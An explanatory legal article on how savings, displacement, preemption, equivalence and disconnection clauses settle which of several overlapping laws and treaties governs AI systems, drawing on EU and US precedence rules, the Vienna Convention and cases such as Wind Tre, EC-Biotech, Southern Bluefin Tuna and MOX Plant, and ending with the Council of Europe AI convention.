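# Savings clauses and precedence rules between overlapping AI laws

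## What kinds of clause decide which law applies to an AI system?

An AI system usually falls under more than one law, because legislatures have written rules specifically for AI, while older rules on personal data, consumer sales, medical devices or online platforms also cover the same products. A precedence rule decides which of two applicable laws governs a matter. Precedence rules include old maxims that judges apply without any text and clauses that drafters put into the laws themselves. The best-known clause is the savings clause, which leaves another law, or rights under it, unaffected, often in the words "without prejudice to".

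A general-purpose AI model, one that can write, code and answer questions in many fields, can fall under several laws at once when the company that trained it releases it in Europe and the United States. In the European Union, the AI Act has placed duties on providers of such models since August 2025, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as the company processes personal data. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, point out that a very large search engine offering such a model may owe one risk assessment under the AI Act and another under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. If a manufacturer builds the model into a medical device, product-safety law also applies. Some European states have their own AI statutes, and the Council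 of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI convention that binds the states that join it. In the United States, the company faces a patchwork of state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to outlast the November midterm elections, though the elections could bring a federal standard.

### How the layers rank by default

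In EU law, the founding treaties rank first, followed by international agreements that the EU has concluded and then the EU's own legislation. Within that legislation, an act's form gives it no priority, according to Lenaerts, Van Nuffel and Corthaut (2021), in *Union Law and its Effects in the National Legal Systems*. A regulation, which applies directly in every member state, does not outrank a directive, which each state must write into national law. Both outrank a delegated act, by which the European Commission supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law. When acts of equal rank conflict, courts use two maxims: the later rule prevails (*lex posterior*), and so does the more specific one (*lex specialis*). According to Lenaerts and colleagues, these maxims work only if the legislature meant the later or more specific provision to limit or replace the other.

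EU law takes precedence over national law. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) established this primacy in 1964 in *Costa v ENEL*, a case about an Italian law nationalising the electricity industry. The Italian parliament had passed that law after the treaty it conflicted with, but the treaty still took precedence (Mańko 2024). EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law* explains that primacy applies to all national acts, whichever branch of government issues them. The judges created the rule themselves, and *Costa and the primacy of Union law* notes that the EU treaties still do not contain it. A national rule still applies to matters the EU rule does not cover.

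The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Regulations that federal agencies issue under powers from Congress have the same effect, as Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) explains. State law can in turn displace local law. Under the classical position in international law, each country decides how treaties rank within its own legal system.

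All of these rankings apply between levels of law. They don't settle conflicts between two EU regulations or between the statutes of two US states. Even where one law outranks another, the higher lawmaker may prefer to let the lower law stand. Drafters use clauses both to settle conflicts within a level and to preserve lower laws.

### The clauses, and what happens when two of them meet

Most of the examples use two invented laws of equal rank. The Model Act requires AI developers to report a serious incident within fifteen days, while the Platform Act requires online services to report one within three days. An AI developer offers its model as an online service, and a serious incident occurs.

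Suppose the Model Act contains a savings clause: "This Act is without prejudice to the Platform Act." Both duties stand, and the company owes two reports. Adding a matching clause to the Platform Act changes nothing, because both laws still apply. Savings clauses keep protection in place, but they create extra paperwork and don't help when duties conflict. Bitkom's *From Patchwork to Blueprint* (2025) makes this complaint about EU digital law, where several acts leave the GDPR unaffected on paper but change how firms must apply it in practice. Bitkom is a German industry association whose members would like fewer duties, though that doesn't weaken the logic of its argument. It asks for specific precedence rules instead of savings clauses.

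*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, describes several forms of American savings clause. Some provide that the federal law does not displace state law. Others provide that obeying the federal rule does not excuse a firm from liability under state law, or that existing legal remedies survive. None of these guarantees that state law will survive. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court relied on a savings clause to hold that a car-safety statute did not expressly displace claims against a manufacturer, but it also held that federal law displaced those claims by implication.

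A displacement clause turns off all or part of one law where another applies: "Where the Platform Act applies to an incident, the reporting duty in this Act does not." Under this clause, the company files only one report, within three days. If the Platform Act has a matching clause that defers to this Act, the result depends on what triggers the two clauses. If each duty lapses whenever the incident falls within the other law's *scope*, both lapse, because the incident is within both scopes. If each duty lapses only where the other actually *applies*, exactly one survives, but the company can't tell from either text which one.

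General laws meant to fill gaps left by other laws often contain a residual clause, such as "This Act applies only where no other law specifically provides for incident reports." The drafter then doesn't have to list every sectoral statute or guess at future ones. But if two laws both contain this clause and both specifically provide for incident reports, then on a literal reading each gives way to the other and neither applies. A court would probably try hard to avoid this result, perhaps by asking which provision is more specific. Until a court rules, a company covered by both laws has an arguable case that it doesn't have to report.

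Under an equivalence clause, compliance with one law counts as compliance with another, as in "A report that satisfies the Platform Act also satisfies this Act." For example, meeting the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Graux and colleagues warn, however, that the two laws align only in part and leave room for dispute. A more cautious version of the clause reduces one law's duties only where the other gives equivalent protection, so someone has to judge whether it does. If both invented Acts accept each other's reports without such a test, the company can satisfy both by meeting either the three-day or the fifteen-day deadline, and will presumably choose the longer one.

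A disconnection clause is a treaty clause under which members of a union apply the union's rules, not the treaty's, among themselves. For example, "Parties that are members of the Northern Union shall apply Union rules among themselves" would leave those states bound by the treaty in their dealings with its other parties. Such clauses are familiar enough that a study group of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on developing international law, had a paper on them. If two treaties both have such a clause for the same union, its members apply neither treaty among themselves, and the union's rules apply if it has any on the point. If the clauses name different unions and a state belongs to both, the state has two sets of common rules and no order of precedence between them.

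A preemption clause overrides the law of a lower level of government, so federal law can preempt state law and state law can preempt local law. An invented example is "No state may enforce a law on the safety of AI models." Congress has had drafts of such clauses before it in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House text from June, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would pair a duty of care for AI firms with an override of state AI laws. Two federal preemption clauses together remove more state law rather than cancel each other out, because both target state law. If a federal clause preempts state law and a state clause preempts city law, only the federal rule remains. Little law then covers the matter if the federal rule is thin, or for the first year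 if the rule takes effect a year after the clause.

A higher lawmaker can set a floor, a minimum that others may exceed, with a clause such as "States may require earlier reports." A ceiling forbids them to go further. The US meat-inspection statute sets a ceiling, because it bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down California slaughterhouse rules under it, even though, as Adkins and colleagues note, slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets of rules. EU lawyers draw much the same contrast between partial and full harmonisation. A company subject to two floors can comply with both by meeting the higher one. If two federal statutes set ceilings, states can regulate only up to the lower one. But if one federal statute allows stricter state rules and another forbids them, the precedence of federal over state law can't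 resolve the conflict, because both statutes are federal.

### When do two laws conflict?

Many displacement clauses apply only "in case of conflict", so their effect depends on how "conflict" is defined. In the narrow sense, two rules conflict when nobody can obey both. The invented reporting deadlines do not conflict in this sense, because a report on the second day meets both. In the broad sense, two rules also conflict when one frustrates or forbids what the other allows. Suppose the Model Act permits a company to publish its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the Platform Act prohibits it. The rules conflict only in the broad sense, because the company can obey both by publishing nothing.

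International lawyers have long disagreed about what counts as a conflict between rules. The International Law Commission's 2006 report on fragmentation defined conflict broadly. Its test, quoted in the commentary *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), is whether "two rules or principles suggest different ways of dealing with a problem". *The Definition of ‘Norm Conflict’ in International Law and Legal Theory* (Vranes 2006) gives the best reason for this view. If a permission can never conflict with a duty, lawyers cannot use the maxims favoring later and more specific rules to decide whether the permission should prevail. The duty then prevails by default, even where the legislature intended the permission as an exception.

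US preemption law uses both ideas. Federal law overrides state law if complying with both is impossible, or if the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. Adkins and colleagues report that the Supreme Court has found compliance impossible even where a firm could have avoided the conflict by taking its product off the market.

The EU's leading case on the question arose after the Italian competition authority, the AGCM, fined the telephone companies Wind €200,000 and Vodafone €250,000 in 2012. They had sold SIM cards with internet and voicemail services already switched on, and charged for those services, without properly telling customers. The authority relied on Italian rules implementing the EU's general directive on unfair commercial practices. Article 3(4) of that directive gives precedence to more specific EU rules "in the case of conflict". A regional court annulled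 the fines, reasoning that telecommunications law was the more specific regime and gave the telecoms regulator sole power to act. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the EU court whether "conflict" meant a radical contradiction between the rules or merely a difference.

In *Wind Tre* (2018), the CJEU adopted a test close to the narrow sense of conflict. It held that a conflict must go "beyond a mere disparity or simple difference" and exists only where the specific rules impose obligations that are incompatible with the general directive and leave the firm no discretion. The telecoms directives required certain information in contracts, but they had no rule on charging for unsolicited services, and one of them contained a savings clause for EU consumer law. The general directive therefore applied, and EU law did not prevent the competition authority from imposing the fines.

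*Wind Tre* was a fairly easy case because the telecoms directives had no rule on the practice in question. The CJEU decided a harder one in April 2026, *Lidl Italia Srl v Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2026). Lidl had sold pasta in packets that emphasised its Italian origin although much of the wheat was foreign, and the AGCM fined it €1 million under the general consumer rules. The specific law, an EU regulation on food information, did cover this conduct. One recital (an explanatory passage in a law's preamble) of the general consumer directive reads like a residual clause, under which the directive applies only where no specific EU provisions regulate the practice. On that wording alone, the directive would not have applied. But the Court also required a conflict between the two laws, found none, and let both apply.

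However, the Court added that a practice that meets all the food regulation's fairness requirements may not, in principle, be banned under the general directive. This is close to an equivalence clause, which neither law contains. Both judgments interpret a single clause in a consumer directive. A court interpreting the word "conflict" in an AI law has good reason to start from them, but much less reason if the law uses another trigger, such as "where the other law applies".

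### Duplication, contradiction, gap and choice of forum

Duplication occurs when two laws require much the same thing and a firm must do it twice. Bitkom gives a clear example from German insurance, where firms must report a serious computer incident to the same financial regulator twice, once under an EU regulation and once under national law. Duplication costs firms money but doesn't necessarily reduce protection. Graux and colleagues expect the burden to fall more heavily on start-ups than on large multinationals, which suggests that a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can usually absorb it.

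Extra work does not resolve a contradiction between laws. Bitkom reports that technical rules under the EU's financial-resilience regulation let firms keep pseudonymised data (data with the direct identifiers replaced) in test systems, while the GDPR treats such data as personal and generally forbids keeping it there. This is a contradiction only in the broad sense, because a bank can comply with both by not storing the data in test systems. A contradiction in the narrow sense would leave the bank no lawful option.

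A gap is a matter that no law effectively covers, either because each law defers to another or because the replacement law is not yet in force. Gaps are harder to find than duplication because firms have no extra duty to complain about. CEPS (2022), a Brussels think tank, looked for gaps by comparing the draft AI Act with fourteen other EU laws.

Choice of forum arises when a duty still applies but the firm can influence which court, regulator or regime will enforce it. Choosing the one likely to be most favourable is forum shopping. Lidl argued that only the food regulation governed its packaging. Italy's maximum fine for misleading food information under that regulation was €24,000, less than a fortieth of what Lidl had been ordered to pay. In regulatory arbitrage, the firm goes further and arranges its business or product so that the lighter rules apply. The invented company would be engaging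 in arbitrage if it moved its online service into a separate subsidiary so that only the fifteen-day deadline still bound the developer.

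## What does international law do when two treaties overlap?

Treaties normally have equal rank, and no legislature sits above the states that make them, so rank rarely determines which of two overlapping treaties prevails. By contrast, EU law takes precedence over national law, and US federal law takes precedence over state law. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) lists two main exceptions to the equality of treaties. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, such as the ban on genocide or torture, is void, and duties under the United Nations Charter prevail over duties under other agreements. Neither exception is likely to resolve a conflict over how quickly one government must report an AI system's failure to another.

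When two treaties overlap, states rely on the clauses they wrote into them and, if those don't resolve the overlap, on the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 treaty about how treaties work.

### Article 30 of the Vienna Convention

Article 30 covers successive treaties on "the same subject matter", and lawyers reach it fairly late in the analysis. *Successive Treaties*, a chapter of Aust's textbook on treaty law, discusses it alongside Article 59 and notes that interpretation alone may remove an inconsistency between two bilateral treaties. Article 59 ends an earlier treaty when all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject, if they meant the later one to govern or if the two could not be applied together. Article 30 covers the remaining cases, in which both treaties are still in force.

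Article 30 applies only to treaties on the "same subject matter". On a narrow reading, a trade treaty and an environmental treaty have different subjects, so the article doesn't apply even if one requires a customs officer to admit a cargo and the other requires her to stop it. On a broader reading, the test is whether performing one treaty interferes with performing the other.

Paragraph 1 of Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties preserves the priority of the UN Charter. Under paragraph 2, if a treaty specifies that it is "subject to" another treaty, or that it is not to be considered incompatible with it, the other treaty prevails. The other treaty can be earlier or later, so negotiators can defer to an agreement that does not exist yet. Because of paragraph 2, a savings clause that is clear enough to count as a statement of subordination has more force between treaties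 than the same words have between two statutes of equal rank, where both duties apply and neither prevails.

Paragraph 3 applies when every party to the earlier treaty has also joined the later one. The later treaty prevails only where the two conflict, and the rest of the earlier treaty stays in force.

Multilateral treaties rarely fit paragraph 3, because states join them one at a time and some never join. Paragraph 4 therefore applies to each pair of states separately. Between two states that belong to both treaties, the later treaty prevails, as under paragraph 3. Between a state that belongs to both and a state that belongs to only one, the treaty they share governs. Under paragraph 5, these rules do not excuse a state that has made incompatible promises to different partners.

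An invented example shows how a state can end up with conflicting treaty obligations. States A, B and C conclude an Incident Treaty, which requires each to send the other two, within fifteen days, any report of a serious AI incident that a developer files with its regulator. Two years later, A and B conclude a Secrecy Treaty without C, under which only their two governments may see such reports. When a developer in A then files a report, A must send it to C under the Incident Treaty but would breach the Secrecy Treaty by doing so.

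The Secrecy Treaty governs between A and B, because both states are parties to both treaties and it is the later one. The Incident Treaty governs between A and C, because it is the only treaty they share. The Secrecy Treaty can't take away C's right to a copy, since a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. A therefore has a duty to B to keep silent and a duty to C to send the report. This is a conflict in the narrow sense because A cannot perform both duties.

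Article 30 does not say which duty A should perform, and the Commission concluded that no general rule could settle this. A has to choose, and it is then responsible to the partner whose treaty it breaches, unless that partner agrees to release it. If A withholds the report and the breach is serious enough, C may be able to suspend the Incident Treaty towards A under Article 60 and stop sending A its own reports. These rules do not favour the duty that protects more people. A will presumably breach its duty to whichever partner can do it less harm, which is a poor result if C is a small country that relies on A's reports because it has no large developers of its own.

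The Commission found little case law on successive treaties and gives one example, *Slivenko v. Latvia*. In a 2002 decision on whether it could hear the complaint, the European Court of Human Rights held that Latvia could not use an earlier bilateral treaty with Russia to limit the European Convention on Human Rights. A state that ratifies the Convention must bring its law into line with it, and the Court extended this reasoning to treaties the state had already signed.

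### Changes among some of the parties

A and B could have tried to present their Secrecy Treaty as a private amendment. Article 41 allows two or more parties to modify a multilateral treaty among themselves if the treaty provides for this. If the treaty is silent, they may still do so as long as the change does not affect the other parties' rights or duties, or depart from a provision on which the treaty's purpose as a whole depends. In either case, they must normally notify the other parties.

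The Secrecy Treaty fails the Article 41 test because C would stop receiving its reports. An agreement between A and B to send each other reports within three days would pass, since C would still receive its copy by the fifteenth day. According to the International Law Commission, states often use such side agreements to go further than the original treaty. For changes of this kind, Article 41 makes the original treaty a minimum standard.

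The case is harder if A and B agree to stop sending reports to each other but keep sending them to C. C still gets everything it was promised. But if the purpose of the Incident Treaty was for every regulator to learn from every incident, the agreement defeats that purpose between A and B. Article 41 would probably forbid the agreement for that reason, though C might struggle to show what it had lost.

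### Disconnection clauses

Disconnection clauses, which let EU members apply EU rules among themselves, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Because the treaty provides for the change, Article 41's conditions for treaties that do not address such changes do not apply, and every other party accepts the arrangement by joining. In an early example, the Council of Europe's 1989 convention on cross-border television, EU parties apply European Community rules to one another and apply the convention between themselves only where no Community rule governs the subject. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a similar clause.

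The EU has a reason to want disconnection clauses. Its members have transferred some of their lawmaking powers to it, and EU law binds them whatever they sign elsewhere. Without a disconnection clause, a new convention could displace older EU rules between two members under treaty law, while EU law still required them to apply those rules.

One of the Commission's forty-two conclusions sets standards for conflict clauses in general, though none mentions disconnection clauses by name. Conflict clauses may not affect the rights of third parties. They should be as clear and specific as possible, refer to particular provisions, leave the treaty's object and purpose intact, and be linked where appropriate to a dispute settlement procedure. The television clause does badly on specificity because it covers the whole convention and refers to rules that the EU can rewrite after the other parties have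 ratified.

Constantin Economidès, a Greek member of the study group, co-wrote a 2006 article calling the practice open to criticism. One complaint is that the clause is unequal, because only one group of parties can use it. Another is that parties outside the EU can't know what they have agreed to, because EU rules change. The usual defence is that they consented to the clause and lose nothing by it, since an EU member still owes Norway or Switzerland every duty in the convention.

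That defence is strong for treaties that amount to an exchange between governments, but weaker for treaties that protect individuals. If the EU rule protects people less than the convention does, the person who loses protection lives inside the EU and is not a party to the convention, and no outside government has an obvious reason to complain on her behalf. The Commission recognises this kind of harm elsewhere in its conclusions, where it warns that special rules may not prevail if they damage "third party beneficiaries".

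Later drafting addressed part of the criticism. Under the Council of Europe's 2005 convention against human trafficking, EU rules apply between EU members only where they govern the particular subject and apply to the specific case. Using EU rules must also not affect the convention's purpose or its full application with other parties. This protects individuals better than the 1989 wording did, but it leaves open who decides whether an EU rule governs the subject.

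### Where the more specific rule fits in

Article 30 gives priority by date and does not mention specificity. The Commission nevertheless treats *lex specialis* as a generally accepted technique in international law, reasoning that a more concrete rule usually takes better account of the situation and of what the parties wanted. It declined to rank the two maxims. Whether the later rule or the more specific one should prevail depends on the context.

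When a specific rule takes priority over a general one, the general rule normally remains valid, guides the reading of the specific rule and fills its gaps. If a specialised regime fails altogether, for instance because its institutions stop working, the general law applies again. The Commission illustrates the general rule's continuing role with the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court held that the human right to life still applies in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict, as the more specific law, determines whether a particular killing is "arbitrary" and so violates that right.

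The principle that the more specific rule prevails (lex specialis) is hard to apply to AI because lawyers often can't tell which rule is more specific. The International Law Commission offers no test for this, remarking only that lawyers can usually tell from the context. When a hospital buys a diagnostic model, for example, a treaty on AI is more specific about the technology and a treaty on medical products is more specific about its use, so either could count as the more specific rule.

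The Commission also limited the maxim about later rules, which is strongest between treaties in the same regime, meaning those that share institutions or pursue similar aims. When a trade treaty overlaps with an environmental treaty, the later one need not be presumed to take priority, and the states concerned should try to accommodate both. All of this rests on a principle of harmonisation, under which interpreters should read several rules on one issue, as far as possible, as a single set of compatible duties.

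These positions are sensible, but they leave a great deal to the judgment of whoever applies them, and they are not binding. According to a United Nations summary of the Commission's work, the Commission took note of the conclusions but did not adopt them as its own. It also left aside the question of which court or tribunal should decide when regimes collide, because it thought the institutions could best deal with that themselves. According to a UN account of the 2006 debate on this work in the General Assembly's legal committee, Germany's representative remarked that everyone felt some unease about the fragmentation of international law but that the exact worry was hard to identify.

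### Reading treaties together, and the biotech case

Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention gives harmonisation a textual basis by requiring interpreters of a treaty to consider other relevant international rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". Those rules help settle what the treaty means, but the article does not make them prevail over it.

The International Court of Justice relied on it in the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), after the United States had attacked Iranian platforms in the Gulf. A 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries had a vaguely worded exception for measures to protect essential security interests. The Court refused to read that exception independently of the general law on the use of force. The Commission adds that later law can also inform the meaning of an old treaty, especially where the treaty uses open terms that have to follow technical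 change.

The provision does not make clear whether "the parties" are the states in the dispute or all the states that have joined the treaty being interpreted. This question was central to *EC–Biotech*, in which the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the European Communities, which later became part of the EU, had stopped approving genetically modified products. According to the WTO's summary (2006), the panel found that the Communities had applied a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, although they denied that it existed, and that the resulting delays breached the WTO agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health.

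The Communities wanted the panel to read that agreement in light of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which more than 130 countries had adopted in January 2000. The Protocol covers trade in living modified organisms and lets an importing state take precautions when the science is uncertain. According to the American Society of International Law briefing *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, the United States replied that it was not a party to the Protocol. The panel agreed that the Protocol did not apply between the Communities and the complaining countries, because none of those countries had joined it.

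That would have been enough to decide the matter, but the panel also gave a broader reason. *New Jewels Buried in 1000+ Pages GMO report* (2006), a commentary on a trade-law blog, highlights the panel's statement that only treaties binding every WTO member qualify under Article 31(3)(c). A panel therefore has no duty to consider a treaty that binds only the states in the dispute, though this panel left open whether one could choose to. The panel also accepted that other treaties, like dictionaries, can be evidence of a word's ordinary meaning, but saw no need to use the Protocol that way.

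One argument for the wider reason is that WTO rules should mean the same thing for every member, and they would not if panels read them together with the Protocol in some disputes and without it in others. A serious drawback is that almost no other treaty binds all WTO members, of which there were about 150 at the time. On this reading, the more countries join a treaty, the less other law an interpreter has to consider. Critics have called the approach too restrictive and would treat Article 31(3)(c) as a basic duty to consider any outside rule that covers the issue. The Commission takes a looser view than the panel. It regards other treaties as particularly relevant where the parties to the treaty under interpretation have also joined them, or where those treaties show a common understanding of a term.

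### How the Cartagena savings clause failed

If the United States had joined the Protocol, the panel would have faced a worse problem, because the preamble addresses WTO law in two competing recitals. One provides that the Protocol does not imply a change in any party's rights and duties under existing agreements. The next states that this is not intended to subordinate the Protocol to other agreements. Countries that exported genetically modified crops wanted the first recital, and countries that wanted freedom to restrict imports insisted on the second.

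On its own, the no-change recital looks like the kind of statement that Article 30(2) requires, so WTO law would prevail. But the no-subordination recital contradicts that reading. The default rule then applies, and the Protocol should prevail between its parties as the later treaty. However, trade law and environmental law are different regimes, and the Commission gives little weight to dates when treaties belong to different regimes. A government could defend either answer in good faith. Preambles also carry less weight than operative articles, since interpreters use them mainly to interpret those articles.

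The Cartagena Protocol could have used better wording, like that of the North American Free Trade Agreement, which took effect in 1994. An operative article of that agreement names several environmental treaties, including the one on trade in endangered species. If a trade duty is inconsistent with specific trade obligations in one of those treaties, the environmental treaty prevails, provided that a country with several equally effective and reasonably available ways to comply chooses the one least inconsistent with the trade agreement. A similar clause in the Protocol would have settled which treaty prevailed between two countries that had joined both regimes. It would have made no difference in *EC–Biotech*, because a clause does not bind a state that has not joined the treaty containing it.

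### Southern Bluefin Tuna

The Commission set aside the question of which tribunal decides a dispute. That question has mattered most in disputes about the sea. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), concluded in 1982, allows one party to take another to a tribunal without asking for its consent again, which many other treaties don't allow. A state whose grievance falls under several treaties therefore has a reason to describe it as an UNCLOS dispute.

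In 1999, Australia and New Zealand objected to Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. All three countries belonged to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) and to a 1993 convention on that species. Japan wanted to stay within Article 16 of the tuna convention, which lists peaceful ways to settle disputes but lets a case go to court or arbitration only if every side agrees. Australia and New Zealand started arbitration under UNCLOS instead. Japan had to accept it because arbitration was the default under UNCLOS and none of the three had chosen another procedure in advance.

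Before the arbitrators were in place, the two countries asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg for interim measures. The Tribunal held that the tuna convention did not exclude their right to invoke UNCLOS, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental treaty law. Scoop's *Southern Blue Fin Tuna Case*, a release on a New Zealand news site, reports that, as a result, Japan could do no further experimental fishing beyond the existing quotas until the case ended.

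The case ended on 4 August 2000, when the five arbitrators declined jurisdiction, which also ended the limits on Japan's fishing. The decisive clause was Article 281 of UNCLOS. If states have agreed on their own way of settling a dispute, UNCLOS procedures apply only if that method has failed and the agreement "does not exclude any further procedure". The law report *Southern Bluefin Tuna Case* (2000) lists the issues before the tribunal, including whether there was one dispute or two and whether the tuna convention ruled out recourse to UNCLOS. The tribunal found a single dispute that arose under both treaties. It then held that Article 16 of the tuna convention excluded the UNCLOS procedures, even though the article doesn't mention them.

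Röben (2002), in *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases*, calls the award "not convincing", and the criticism seems right. The arbitrators held that a regional fisheries agreement with no binding procedure excluded the binding procedure in a global treaty, even though the regional agreement did not expressly say so. In 2015, the arbitrators in the South China Sea case between the Philippines and China instead required a clear statement of exclusion. Neither award binds later tribunals.

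One more sentence in Article 16 of the tuna convention would have avoided the argument. If the drafters had written that the article did not affect dispute settlement under UNCLOS, Australia and New Zealand would have had a ruling on the fishing itself. An express exclusion of UNCLOS would have left the two countries little reason to bring the case under it, and Japan would not have spent a year under interim limits. The convention did contain a savings clause that preserved each party's position on its rights under other treaties, but it was too general to keep the UNCLOS procedure open.

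### The swordfish dispute

Chile and the EU took a dispute over swordfish to different forums. Chile barred foreign vessels from unloading swordfish in its ports if they had caught it in the high seas next to Chilean waters. It regarded the ban as conservation, but the EU, whose Spanish fleet needed the ports, saw it as a barrier to trade. In 2000 the EU went to the WTO, relying on trade rules about freedom of transit and import restrictions. ASIL's *The EU and Chile Suspend the Swordfish Case Proceedings at the WTO* reports that Chile responded by inviting the EU into formal proceedings under UNCLOS. By December the two sides had agreed on a special chamber of five judges at the Hamburg tribunal.

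The two bodies would have judged the same dispute under different treaties. According to the archive summary *Case on Conservation of Swordfish Stocks Between Chile and the European Community*, Chile asked the chamber whether the EU had met its duty under UNCLOS to conserve the stock on the high seas. The WTO panel would have decided whether closing the ports broke trade law. Each side could have won its own case, and Chile would then have had to open its ports to a fleet that the chamber had found to be overfishing, or keep them closed and face trade sanctions.

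No clause gave either procedure precedence. WTO dispute rules require members to bring WTO claims to the WTO. UNCLOS yields to another binding procedure if the parties have agreed to use it for the UNCLOS dispute, but a WTO panel can't decide claims under UNCLOS. The UNCLOS savings clause covers only agreements compatible with UNCLOS, so a tribunal would have had to resolve the conflict before it could apply the clause.

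Neither body ruled. In January 2001 the parties reached a provisional arrangement with a joint research programme, in which four vessels from each side could catch a limited amount of swordfish. Both cases then stopped, though the EU kept the right to revive its WTO claim at any time, according to the European Commission's notice to the WTO, *Chile* (2001). The Hamburg chamber kept its case on the list, issuing further orders in 2003, 2005, 2007 and 2008, until the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) removed it in December 2009. The final Understanding, which the Council of the European Union approved, settled both disputes and turned the provisional arrangement into a lasting commitment to manage the stock together.

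The overlap may have done some good here, since each side could hurt the other and both had reason to bargain. A better clause would have removed the risk of contradictory rulings by requiring the second tribunal to wait for the first, or by giving the conservation question to one of them. But it would also have strengthened whichever side the chosen tribunal suited, so the negotiators of either treaty may well have been unable to agree on it.

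### MOX Plant

Ireland breached EU law through its choice of forum in a dispute with the United Kingdom, then an EU member. In 2001 it began an arbitration under UNCLOS over a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea coast, that made fuel from recycled nuclear material. Ireland argued that Britain had not taken the measures needed to prevent marine pollution. It brought a separate arbitration under a regional marine convention to obtain information about the plant.

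Both countries were bound by Article 292 of the treaty establishing the European Community, which required members to settle disputes about "the interpretation or application of this Treaty" only by the treaty's own methods. In practice, that meant going to the EU's court in Luxembourg. The clause had gone almost unnoticed for fifty years, according to *Freedom of member states to bring disputes before another court or tribunal* (2006). It could still cover Ireland's claims under UNCLOS because the Community had joined UNCLOS alongside its members, and treaties that the Community joined became part of its own law.

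In 2003 the arbitrators suspended the case because they wanted more clarity on the position under EU law, Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time. They still agreed to hear Ireland's request for interim measures. That October, the European Commission took Ireland to court.

The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006) upheld every complaint. The UNCLOS provisions Ireland invoked were part of the Community's legal order, so only the Court could rule on a dispute about them between two members. One of the Court's Advocates General, who advise it before it rules, had called this position a "jurisdictional monopoly". The Court also found no conflict with UNCLOS, which allows another binding procedure to replace its own if the parties have agreed to one. Ireland later withdrew its claim, and no tribunal decided whether the plant unlawfully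 polluted the Irish Sea.

In both MOX Plant and Southern Bluefin Tuna, the complaining states could not pursue their claims under UNCLOS. Ireland could still sue in another forum whose judgments bind, but Australia and New Zealand were left with a procedure that Japan could block.

Article 292 was already strict, and tighter wording would not have helped Ireland win. Ireland lacked notice that the article covered UNCLOS claims. When the Community joined UNCLOS, it could have declared that its members must bring disputes with one another over specified provisions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The outcome would have been the same, but Ireland would probably have learned it in 2001 rather than 2006. The rule is now in Article 344 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. By the Court's reasoning, it would also cover a dispute between two EU members over an AI treaty that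 the EU had joined, to the extent that the provisions at issue fell within the EU's powers.

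## How does the Council of Europe's AI convention rank itself against EU law?

In May 2026 the EU ratified its first AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe has forty-six members, including all twenty-seven EU states. Each party to the convention must keep activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also have measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, and a framework for assessing and reducing risks. People whose human rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision.

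These duties bind the parties, not companies. A party must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so it can count laws it already has. In the convention's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) adds that the aim is to make existing human rights obligations work for AI, and that no provision is intended to create new ones.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU was the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina was the second, on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly log from the treaty office. The log has no further entries on the convention up to 9 November.

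Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists twenty-one signatories: the EU, fifteen Council of Europe members outside the EU, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The United States and the United Kingdom signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026.

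No EU member state has signed for itself, which makes entry into force harder. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members. Since the EU intends to be a party without its member states, those three must come from the nineteen Council of Europe states outside the EU. Bosnia and Herzegovina is the first of those states to ratify. If three more signatories ratified in December 2026, including two of those states, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

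### The clauses on other laws

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the convention's text, which deals with other laws in several places. Under Article 21, a savings clause, nothing in the convention limits or otherwise affects the human rights, or "other related legal rights and obligations", that a party's laws or its other treaties guarantee. Where another treaty guarantees those rights, this wording is probably clear enough to make the convention "subject to" them in the sense of Article 30(2) of the Vienna Convention, so the older European Convention on Human Rights would prevail if the two diverged.

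Article 21 does not protect a trade agreement unless somebody can show that the agreement guarantees a "related" right. Companies may well try to show this, because they can claim protection of their property under European human rights law and free speech under the US Constitution, and Article 21 is not limited to the people whom AI systems affect.

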